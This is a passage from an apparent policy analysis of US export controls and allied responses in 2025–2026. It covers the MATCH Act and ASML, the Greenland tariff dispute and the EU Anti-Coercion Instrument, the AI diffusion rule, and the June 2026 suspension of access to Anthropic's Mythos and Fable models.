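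Allies also risk Chinese retaliation. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected in July to the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill. European carmakers ran short of chips when China retaliated earlier over Nexperia, and the MATCH Act has no fund or guarantee for allies hit by retaliation. Under the House bill, officials would only assess incentives. The Senate bill describes an agreement that uses "positive incentives" as the most sustainable path, but it does not provide any either.

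### What the allies have done

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill, citing economic risk and sovereignty, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten and trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma promised to do "everything in their power" to have it scrapped, IO+ reported. Sjoerdsma arranged to fly from a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates to Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said in late November or early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, not impose them unilaterally.

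Japan has almost as much at stake. Nikon also makes immersion machines, and Canon and Tokyo Electron could lose Chinese sales too. Japan also fears for its mineral supply. *Bolting the door* reports that Toyota privately warned the Japanese government that China might cut off those minerals.

Up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said it is getting "harder and harder" to present American pressure as a matter of national security.

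European governments have few good countermeasures. The Netherlands could order ASML to ignore the American controls, as Britain did with John Brown in 1982. The EU could add the MATCH Act to its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions laws. Either step would expose ASML to penalties from both sides, as happened to Dresser France. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument targets foreign governments, so it would not put ASML in that position, but Washington could defend the bill as a security measure. The Dutch could also threaten to stop ASML from servicing American chip factories, which need that servicing as much as Chinese ones do. But doing so would hurt ASML's best customers and stop production of chips that Europe uses, so Washington is unlikely to believe the threat.

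### American chips for China

The bill follows the Trump administration's stated policy towards allies. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House urged allies to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill" by selling China what American companies no longer could. It proposed responding to backfilling with the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs, which penalise countries for their trade with a third country. It also proposed controls on chipmaking-machine components, many of which no country then restricted.

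That same month, the administration again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. It had stopped those sales in April 2025. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from them. On 8 December 2025, President Trump approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. A year later, Washington still allowed H200 sales to China case by case, according to Faisal. When Trump met Xi in September 2026, Senate Democrats were pressing him over chip export controls (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)).

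The case for selling China chips while withholding lithography machines is coherent. An AI chip becomes outdated within a few years, so its buyer must come back for another. A lithography machine can print chips for a decade or more and makes China less dependent on foreign suppliers. But an H200 gives a Chinese AI developer computing power immediately, with no need to wait for Chinese factories to improve. It is also hard for the American government to ask a Dutch company to give up its Chinese revenue for the sake of security while taking a quarter of Nvidia's.

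If Lisa Martin's account of how coalitions form is right, this inconsistency will lose Washington some cooperation. The bill would make American toolmakers share the losses on machines, but Congress is asking less of Nvidia. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, but it would not cover the H200, which is a generation older. If Congress passed the whole package, Nvidia could still sell China the H200, released in 2023, while ASML could not sell China a lithography machine designed in the mid-2010s.

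### Will allies who tolerated worse tolerate this?

The Dutch have gone along with one American request after another since 2019, and the alliance survived Suez and the pipeline dispute, but this is weak evidence that the Dutch would accept the MATCH Act. Their earlier concessions cost them little, since ASML's Chinese sales rose steeply while they were adding controls. The MATCH Act would be the first measure to take most of that business away.

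The compliance model suggests how the deadline could make the Dutch more likely to comply. Suppose that by complying, they lose 8 in sales and 2 from looking easy to pressure, for a total of 10. If they refuse and Washington carries out its threat, they lose the same 8 in sales, plus control over their own licences, which is worth 3 to them, for a total of 11. If they refuse and Washington relents, they lose nothing. They would therefore comply only if they thought Washington at least 91% likely to carry out its threat. Presidents often threaten and then relent, but a law that leaves officials no choice could make the threat that credible. The House bill would come closer to that than the Senate bill, which makes the finding optional.

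Even then, a patient government might do better by waiting until the American controls were in force. ASML's sales would then be gone either way, and the Dutch would lose 2 by adopting matching controls and could win back 3. They did much the same in 2024, when they took back licensing of the 1970i and 1980i a year after Washington claimed it. ASML would also keep selling during the wait. At the 2025 rate, its machine sales to China come to about €3.3 billion in 150 days, though the bill would not have blocked all of those sales. The risk is that American officials would not hand control back, since the bill allows this but does not require it. The incentive to wait works against the bill's aim of hurrying allies along, and waiting would also give Chinese factories months to stockpile.

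The 1982 pipeline dispute resembles this one. Then, as now, Washington claimed that its law covered American technology used in European factories. It interfered with contracts that companies had already signed, as a servicing ban would now. It was also selling the Soviet Union grain while asking Europeans to give up orders, much as it now sells China chips.

Washington's position is stronger than it was in 1982. General Electric's French licensee could make the rotors that the American ban held back, but ASML has no substitute for its San Diego business, and the clause on chips would cover almost any machine it could design without American parts. A penalty that cut ASML off from American goods would do far more damage than the one imposed on Dresser France. Four large European governments had companies with pipeline contracts to defend then. ASML is a single company in a fairly small country,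 so the other EU members would be opposing Washington mostly on its behalf.

The Dutch are also much closer to the American view than the Europeans were over Soviet gas. They already refuse to let China have EUV machines and require export licences for the more advanced DUV ones, so the quarrel is about older machines, servicing and who decides. It is easy to imagine a compromise in which the Dutch require licences for servicing at the most advanced Chinese factories. The committee version of the bill moves partway toward this, since it would require a licence for servicing but would not require that the licence be refused.

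Reagan had started the pipeline dispute, so he could end it, and he settled for an agreement that gave him little. Under the House bill, once American controls applied to Dutch machines, officials could lift them only after the Dutch had adopted everything on the list. A modest agreement that let both sides claim success would not be enough.

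## The Greenland tariff threat of January 2026 and the EU's answer

The MATCH Act would push the Dutch further in a direction they are already moving. Three months before its sponsors introduced it, President Trump threatened tariffs to get Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory of about 56,000 people that no European government would consider giving him. He dropped the threat after four days. The European Union did not use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law written for such cases.

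### From the troop deployments to Davos

Trump had talked of buying Greenland since 2019, and Denmark had always replied that it was not for sale. He pressed harder after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. That month he said it "may be a choice" between getting Greenland and preserving NATO, according to ISDP's *Greenland* (2026), a background paper from a Swedish research institute. He argued that Denmark could not protect the island from Russia and China. But a 1951 agreement already gave American forces wide access, and the United States had reduced its presence there from 17 bases and installations to one.

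On 15 January Germany, France, Sweden, Norway, Finland and the Netherlands sent small contingents to Greenland for a Danish exercise, Arctic Endurance. Officially they were responding to American worries about the island's security. Sources in the Danish government later described the force as a tripwire, meant to make an invasion politically harder by putting allied soldiers in its path.

The next day Trump said he might impose tariffs on countries that "don't go along" with his plan (Niemann and Superville, 2026, *Trump threatens to impose tariffs on countries*). On Saturday 17 January he named eight countries: the six that had sent contingents, plus Denmark and Britain. Their goods would face a 10% tariff from 1 February and 25% from 1 June, until the United States had bought Greenland. The legal basis was unclear because the Supreme Court was still considering whether the president could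 use emergency powers to impose tariffs, according to *Trump says 8 EU countries to be charged 10% tariff* (Associated Press, 2026).

The eight governments replied jointly on Sunday. *Statement by Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden* (2026), published by the Norwegian government, warned of a "dangerous downward spiral" and offered talks that respected Danish sovereignty. President Emmanuel Macron of France pressed the EU to consider the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, called an emergency summit. The German soldiers flew home the same day, having finished their reconnaissance (DW (2026)).

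American shares fell sharply on Tuesday 20 January, when markets reopened after Monday's public holiday, and Trump said there was "no going back" on Greenland. On Wednesday, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he again demanded the island but ruled out taking it by force. The European Parliament's negotiators suspended work that day on the laws needed to carry out the EU's 2025 trade deal with Washington. Later on Wednesday Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, announced "the framework of a future deal", and cancelled the tariffs.

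### What Washington obtained

Nobody published a text of this framework, and Danish and NATO officials denied that it affected sovereignty. The three governments then negotiated quietly for months. Trump signed the resulting agreement with the Danish and Greenlandic prime ministers in New York on 22 September 2026.

The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* amends the 1951 agreement and reaffirms Danish sovereignty. It allows the United States to expand its remaining base, Pituffik, and set up new defence areas at Narsarsuaq in the south and Mestersvig in the east. Washington can propose further areas, but the details need mutual agreement. If officials cannot agree within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. Only NATO members may put military installations on the island, according to ABC News' *Danish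 lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026), and the agreement would still apply if Greenland became independent.

That last point may be the most valuable to Washington, since most Greenlandic parties want independence eventually. Washington could probably have had much of the rest without threats. ISDP notes that the 1951 agreement already allowed new defence areas with Danish and Greenlandic consent. Denmark had also adopted a 27.4 billion kroner package for its Arctic forces in October 2025, which ISDP attributes to American pressure. So Trump's wider campaign produced some results, but the tariff threat did not get him what he demanded.

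Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions (Sweden Herald, *Greenland’s Parliament Approves US Defence Agreement, Denmark to Vote on November 19* (2026)). The Danish parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none, after which it needed only a diplomatic note to Washington to take effect. Denmark's foreign minister said that the deal removed all uncertainty over the territory but that trust in the United States needed rebuilding (Bryant, *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US* (2026)). At the signing, Trump had not answered when reporters asked whether he had given up on acquiring the island (ABC News, *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (2026)).

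### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

The tariff threat fit the definition of coercion in the European Union's regulation almost exactly, since Trump threatened a measure affecting trade to make a member state give up territory. Washington could have cited Arctic security as a legitimate concern, but the access it already had under the 1951 agreement would have weakened that argument.

The European Commission first examines the foreign measure, which should normally take no more than four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the national governments vote, to confirm this by qualified majority. This requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto, unlike in CoCom. The Council should normally decide within ten weeks.

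The Commission then asks the foreign government to stop and offers consultations, which can include mediation or a case before an international court. If these fail, it can propose countermeasures, which need a second qualified majority. Besides imposing tariffs on goods, the EU can restrict trade in services, shut foreign companies out of public contracts, limit their investments and suspend protection of their intellectual property. Restrictions on services matter for AI because Europe buys most of its American AI as a service, through cloud computing and paid access to models, which a tariff on goods would not cover.

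However, the countermeasures must not exceed the injury that the EU has suffered. The Commission must also try to limit the harm to Europeans, taking into account whether they have other suppliers. Banning American cloud companies from public contracts would hurt those companies, but some ministries might not find a replacement. The Commission would therefore find it hardest to justify countermeasures in the markets where Europe depends most on the United States.

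### Why the EU did not use it

Time was one obstacle to EU countermeasures. If the Commission had opened a case on 18 January and taken the full four months, it would have finished on 18 May, and the Council could have taken until 27 July to vote. By then the 25% tariff would have been in force for eight weeks. Consultations could have lasted another six months, and the countermeasures could have started up to three months after that, in April 2027. These are upper limits, and determined governments could have moved much faster. But when a foreign government has only made a threat, the EU cannot start countermeasures until that government carries it out. They could therefore have started on 1 February at the earliest, and Trump withdrew the threat before then.

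Getting enough votes was probably the larger obstacle. Trump had threatened only six EU members, since Norway and Britain are outside the EU, and those six have about 43% of its population. At least nine governments that faced no new tariff would have had to vote for a trade fight with the United States. In the assurance game, where each ally acts only if enough others will, the six had little to lose by speaking out because Trump had already named them. Most of the others could still hope to stay out of the dispute. The tariffs would have hurt their exporters indirectly, such as firms that sell parts to German carmakers, but that is a weaker reason to retaliate.

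The Council never voted, so nobody knows which governments would have refused. EU leaders had good reasons for caution, because they needed American help in the negotiations over Ukraine and had accepted a lopsided trade deal in 2025, with a 15% tariff on European exports, to avoid this kind of fight. By the time they met on 22 January the threat was gone, and they were "at pains to cool down the rhetoric", as DW (2026) put it. A summit while the tariffs were still pending would have been a much harder test for them.

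The European Parliament had a quicker option, because the EU still had to pass laws to carry out its side of the trade deal. Parliament's negotiators could stop work on those laws in a day, without proving coercion or waiting for the Council. Bernd Lange, who chairs its trade committee, announced that the deal was on hold "until further notice", according to Wealth Professional's *Trump drops Greenland tariff threat* (2026). The pause withheld a benefit the United States was expecting, which is milder than imposing a penalty. It was the only trade measure any EU institution took that week.

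### Why Trump withdrew the threat

Many officials in Brussels concluded that pushing back works, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *On Greenland, Europe stood up, Trump blinked* (2026). A White House source gave this view some support, telling Reuters that government agencies were still working out the "cycle of retaliation and counter-retaliation" with the EU (*Trump dropped Greenland military option after aides intervened, sources say*, 2026). They had apparently not done so before Trump made the threat, and what they found may have worried them. But European resistance may also have helped provoke the threat. Asked to explain the tariffs, one source in the same article said that Trump "doesn't like being cornered", and he announced them two days after European troops had gone to Greenland.

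Balfour, in *The EU finally used an economic threat against Trump*, credited financial markets instead. The timing fits, since Tuesday was the first day American markets could react and Trump withdrew the threat the next day. He had also changed course on tariffs under market pressure before. The evidence is still circumstantial, because the White House sources in the Reuters article described nervous aides and alarmed allies but did not mention share prices. It is also hard to separate the effect of the markets neatly from that of European retaliation, because investors were selling partly out of fear of a trade war, which would require Europe to retaliate.

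Many Americans opposed Trump's plans for Greenland, but mostly they objected to the use of force. In a YouGov poll, 8% of American adults supported using the military to take Greenland and 73% opposed it. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to bar the Pentagon from spending money on seizing an ally's territory, and most officials in White House meetings urged caution. This opposition probably helps explain why Trump ruled out force. It explains less about why he dropped the tariffs, because the public had been against him for weeks and on Tuesday he was still insisting he would not turn back.

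Trump credited his meeting with Rutte. The meeting cannot explain why he ruled out force, which he had done beforehand, but he cancelled the tariffs right after it. CEPA's president, Alina Polyakova, also concluded that European diplomacy had worked, and noted that allies have usually welcomed a larger American presence. The agreement signed in September is consistent with this account, since a larger presence is most of what Washington got. But Denmark had never refused that, so Rutte had little new to offer beyond helping Trump present an old offer as a success.

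The most likely explanation combines these. The sell-off gave Trump a reason to stop that week, and Rutte gave him a way to do it without admitting defeat. European unity contributed to both, because without it investors would have had less to fear and Denmark might have offered more. It is impossible to tell from a single case how much that unity mattered, and a government that expects the next threat to collapse the same way is taking a considerable risk.

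Still, the retreat makes a president's tariff threats less believable, so Washington may gain more from writing its threats into law, as the MATCH Act would.

### What carried over into technology

In the dispute over Greenland, governments sent troops, France and Canada opened consulates in the capital, Nuuk, and the European Parliament held up the trade deal. The Netherlands was one of the eight countries on Trump's list, yet its export controls on ASML's machines were still in force in December 2026. This is unsurprising, because the Dutch government had its own security reasons for keeping the best machines from China, and selling them there to punish the United States would have harmed the Netherlands too.

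Predictions about cloud services and public procurement went further than the documented evidence. CSIS's *Why Greenland Could Spur Europe’s Digital Awakening*, written by Emily Benson as the crisis was building, forecast that American threats would speed up European efforts to depend less on American technology. But most of the evidence it cited was from before the crisis. Denmark had turned to open-source software after service disruptions, and the EU had announced its plans for large AI data centres in 2025. The crisis may have strengthened the case for these existing programmes.

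Benson also listed steps the EU could take, including restricting exports of critical inputs and adopting its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Such a rule would let Brussels claim jurisdiction over chips made with ASML machines anywhere in the world. These were options rather than government proposals, and Benson thought a complete break with American suppliers highly unlikely because it would be painful and expensive.

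More modestly, Europe could protect a few essential services, such as government data storage and public health systems, and spread the rest across several American suppliers while European ones grow. Benson expected this to cost American companies little at first. Their losses could become serious in the long run if Europeans kept doubting that the United States was a reliable partner.

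## Withholding American chips and models from allies, 2025 and 2026

Europe could have answered the tariffs that Trump threatened over Greenland with tariffs of its own. It cannot respond in kind when Washington withholds advanced AI chips or models, because European companies make nothing comparable. The United States moved to restrict its allies' access twice between January 2025 and June 2026. It ranked countries as buyers of AI chips, then dropped the ranking before exporters had to apply it. Later it barred foreigners from two of the strongest AI models, and for eighteen days almost nobody anywhere could use them.

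### Ranking countries as buyers of chips

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule. It required an American licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). It also extended licensing to the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. The rule sorted countries into three tiers by how easily their buyers could get chips. The top tier held the United States and 18 allies, which could buy without limit, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy almost nothing. About 120 countries in between faced caps, by the count in Digital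 Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top rank: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 were in the middle rank, and 14 of those belonged to NATO. Poland, which was spending a larger share of its income on defence than any other ally, ranked below Ireland, which is not in NATO. Clifford Chance describes the top rank as countries that protect technology well and share American security interests. Requiring good protection makes sense, because a smuggler can send chips on to China from any country with weak controls. But BIS split the EU, a single market without internal customs checks, between two ranks.

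The Biden White House set the ordinary cap at about 50,000 advanced processors per country, to last until the end of 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 processors did not count towards it, so the rule would hardly have affected a Polish university. A Polish company planning a data centre with 60,000 processors would have exceeded the cap by itself, and would have needed a special authorisation from Washington with security conditions attached. A German competitor could have bought all 60,000 freely. Polish companies could still have rented computing power from American cloud providers, which could get a general authorisation to build abroad, so the caps favoured renting from Americans over owning the processors.

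A government could also double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy. This made the rule partly a bargaining tool. Like the zero threshold that BIS applied to ASML's older machines in 2023, the rule included a condition that an ally could meet by changing its policy, and a middle-ranked ally that did so would have been better off.

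No government saw how the rule would work in practice. BIS had given exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of it. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement, as WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* reports. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and noted that nobody had ever enforced it.

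### The model cutoff of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, about 200 by June, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, a version for the general public with more safeguards, followed on 9 June. Mythos 5 was to go to the selected organisations.

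Anthropic received the US government's order three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, though it disputed how serious this was.

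Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody. The software developer Simon Willison, who was running a script that queried Fable 5 every minute, recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models kept working.

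On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. The approval therefore covered a British engineer at an approved company in Texas but not one protecting the grid in Leeds. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns.

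Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick announced that the controls were withdrawn and that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

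### A new reading of export law

Export controls normally apply when goods or technical information cross a border or reach a foreigner. Anthropic's models never left its servers, and users sent them questions over the internet and received answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two ways in which the June order was new. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and BIS had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

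Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order annulled, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The order was in force for eighteen days, which was too short for a court to settle the question, and the government never had to defend it in that time.

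Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that such an order does not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that no interagency review took place. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no formal say in an order that affected every ally.

European governments had weaker legal objections than in the 1982 pipeline dispute, which concerned factories on their own soil. Anthropic is an American company and its models ran from the United States, so European governments could not order anyone to restore access.

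### How allied governments reacted

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner for digital policy, responded on 15 June that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, and remained a reliable partner, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Ralf Wintergerst, head of the German digital industry association Bitkom, complained more bluntly that Germany and Europe depended on the American government's goodwill for access to the strongest models. In remarks reported by Euronext's *Macron says he expects progress*, President Macron appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment.

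There is much less public record of how the British, Canadian and Dutch governments responded. Britain and Canada took part in talks about the restrictions at that week's G7 summit, while the Netherlands, which is not a G7 member, depended on the EU to speak for it. Britain had some reason for restraint, since its AI Security Institute relies on American developers' cooperation. In Canada the most visible objection was the customer's lawsuit, although by October Ottawa and Brussels were preparing a partnership partly to strengthen their bargaining position on technology. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a July analysis from an American think tank, describes allied governments' reactions as mixed. It adds that within a week more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

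The experts objected that people who defend hospitals and power grids want the strongest tool for finding flaws before an attacker does, and the order took it away from allied defenders along with everyone else. This objection is stronger for Mythos than for Fable, which Anthropic had blocked from most cybersecurity work. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that restricting allies and their safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis caused by AI.

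### The talks on trusted partners

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still off. They discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to three diplomatic sources cited in a Reuters report carried by Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Partners could be countries or companies. Macron led some of the talks and met the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

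Lutnick pitched the idea himself. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* warns that access would become a privilege that Washington could grant or remove at will, and that allies would scramble for a place on the list. Such a scramble would also make joint resistance less likely, because in the assurance game described earlier, a government hoping to make a short list gains by staying quiet while its neighbours complain. The Commission seems to have seen the danger. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that a solution should not be "discriminatory against partners", according to the Grenada Chronicle. The diffusion rule had already shown that an American list could put ten EU members on one side and seventeen on the other.

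The talks produced no public scheme for countries. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington around the end of June to sign Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain pact. Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that Viola mainly asked for guaranteed access to American models and chips but came home without it. The two sides did begin planning a regular technology dialogue that would cover frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

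Some access came through the companies instead. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May, before the cutoff. In September, after months of negotiation, ENISA received Mythos 5 for defensive work only, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5*. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had by then. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the company or the government held that version back. OpenAI gave ENISA its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, at about the same time, as Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. Washington was therefore not keeping all of the newest models from Europe.

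### American controls since the summer

Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 summit. The government's role before a release has grown, but Lutnick withdrew the export order. On 2 June, ten days before the cutoff, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show their strongest models to the government up to 30 days before release. The executive order stated that it did not create a compulsory licence. But on 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, since every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to confirming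 this in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. The method for judging a model's cyber abilities is classified. An allied government therefore cannot tell in advance whether a model its hospitals use is likely to be restricted, or how it could qualify for access.

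The November rule that repealed the diffusion rule created no new ranking of EU members. It requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them to China, and it lets the commerce secretary add countries. European data centres can still buy advanced chips, but a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses them to supply a significant volume of computing to a company headquartered in China. A German cloud provider that already rents such capacity to a Chinese customer has 90 days to get a licence or risks losing future shipments.

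In the same rule, BIS warned governments as well as companies. It said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with measures including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. This makes harm conditional on foreign governments' policies, so it fits the definition of coercion better than anything Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The warning has drawn far less attention in Europe than the eighteen days without Fable, probably because no European country is on the list yet.

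### Was the June cutoff coercion?

The June order does not meet the most basic part of the definition of coercion, because Washington did not ask any foreign government to change a policy. For the same reason, the EU could not have used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Washington set conditions only for Anthropic, which met them, and no decision by the French, British or Dutch government could have restored access to the models sooner.

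Reiners goes further and argues that European fears were overblown. In Reiners's view, the administration reacted hastily to a security scare with the only tool it had, and a government that wanted to coerce its allies would have chosen something less damaging to its own most profitable companies. The circumstances of the order support this view. It came three days after Fable's release, no other department reviewed it, and it cut off American customers too. CEPA reports that the White House called the ban "a last resort", though a government would presumably say so whatever its motive.

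A feud with Anthropic could also explain the order. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. But two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, to limit GPT-5.6. This suggests that officials were generally worried about cyberattacks and treated a company they disliked more harshly. Neither explanation involves pressure on Europe.

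Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, care less about motive. They argue that the order proved Washington can withdraw a model within days, without notice and without regard to alliances. They also describe it as the closing of a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense, and it matches that theory's expectation that Washington would act alone on models. The order is weaker evidence for the claim about alliances, because Americans lost access at the same time. The letters are better evidence. On 12 June Lutnick treated a Danish hospital and a Chinese ministry alike, and on 26 June he made exceptions for American organisations and their staff.

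The restriction could have become coercion if Washington had asked for something in return for access, and the trusted partner idea gave it a chance to do so. Yet the EU joined Pax Silica without any promise of access, and France dropped its objections to the pact only after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls. If officials meant to use access to models as an inducement that month, they made poor use of it. Private conversations at Evian may have gone differently, but the leaders have published no record of them.

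### What an ally should infer when nobody made a demand

Washington made no demand, which is reassuring about its intentions but less so about the risk to allies. A coerced government can at least end the harm by giving in, as the Dutch did each time they tightened controls on ASML. When Washington cuts off a model because of a security concern in California, an ally has nothing to concede. It can prepare for the loss or seek a promise of continued access, but in June there was no time to do either.

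How much one incident should change an ally's view of Washington depends on what the ally believed before. Suppose that in May a government thought it 90% likely that Washington was a dependable supplier, which would cut off models in one year out of fifty, and 10% likely that it was an erratic one, which would do so in two years out of five. The government would then have put the chance of a cutoff in any year at about 6%. Because a cutoff is twenty times likelier from an erratic supplier, after June the government should think it 69% likely that Washington is erratic and raise its estimate for each coming year to 28%. The hedge in the earlier illustration, which cost 8 and halved a loss of 12, was worth buying if the chance of a cutoff was above 27%. These numbers are invented, and a government that had started with more trust would have moved less, but a reasonable government could go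 from dismissing the hedge to buying it after a single incident.

The length of the cutoff matters just as much, and here Reiners has the stronger argument. If 12 stands for the loss from a full year without American models, eighteen days means a loss of roughly 0.6. A hedge that halved this would save 1.5 over five years even if Washington repeated the episode every year, so it would not be worth 8. Most European users switched to another model for two and a half weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses that had built Fable into their daily operations stopped in the middle of tasks. No evidence of lasting damage has emerged, and the two also accept that the danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

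An ally therefore needs to estimate the chance of a long cutoff, and the June episode is a poor guide to that. It ended quickly partly because it hurt Americans. Anthropic had lost the use of its best public model weeks after filing to sell shares to the public, and its American customers wanted the model back. That pressure weakens once a company can separate foreign users from American ones by checking passports or company registrations. The partial release on 26 June was an early, limited example. Approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, while ENISA waited until September, though negotiations over terms caused part of that delay. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will go on to allow different countries different versions of the same model. An ally with a permanently weaker version would never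 experience a cutoff, so it would find it harder to persuade voters to pay for an alternative.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although Washington never cut off its access to GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that allies duplicate a technology when one state controls it, because assurances are never fully credible. The comparison exaggerates how easily Europe could do the same with AI. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more after launch, while a model falls behind within months and its replacement costs more to train.

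Reiners recommends that Washington guarantee Europeans access. A general promise would add little, since Commerce could still issue another private letter on a Friday evening, and Lutnick has expressly kept that right. A narrower promise might be easier to believe. Washington could promise allied governments 60 days' notice before restricting a model already in use, except in an emergency. A hospital or ministry could then switch suppliers before losing access, and Washington could still act on a dangerous model. But the emergency exception would have covered the June order, at least as the White House described it, so allies would also need some say in what counts as an emergency.

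## Joint testing by the AI safety institutes under political strain

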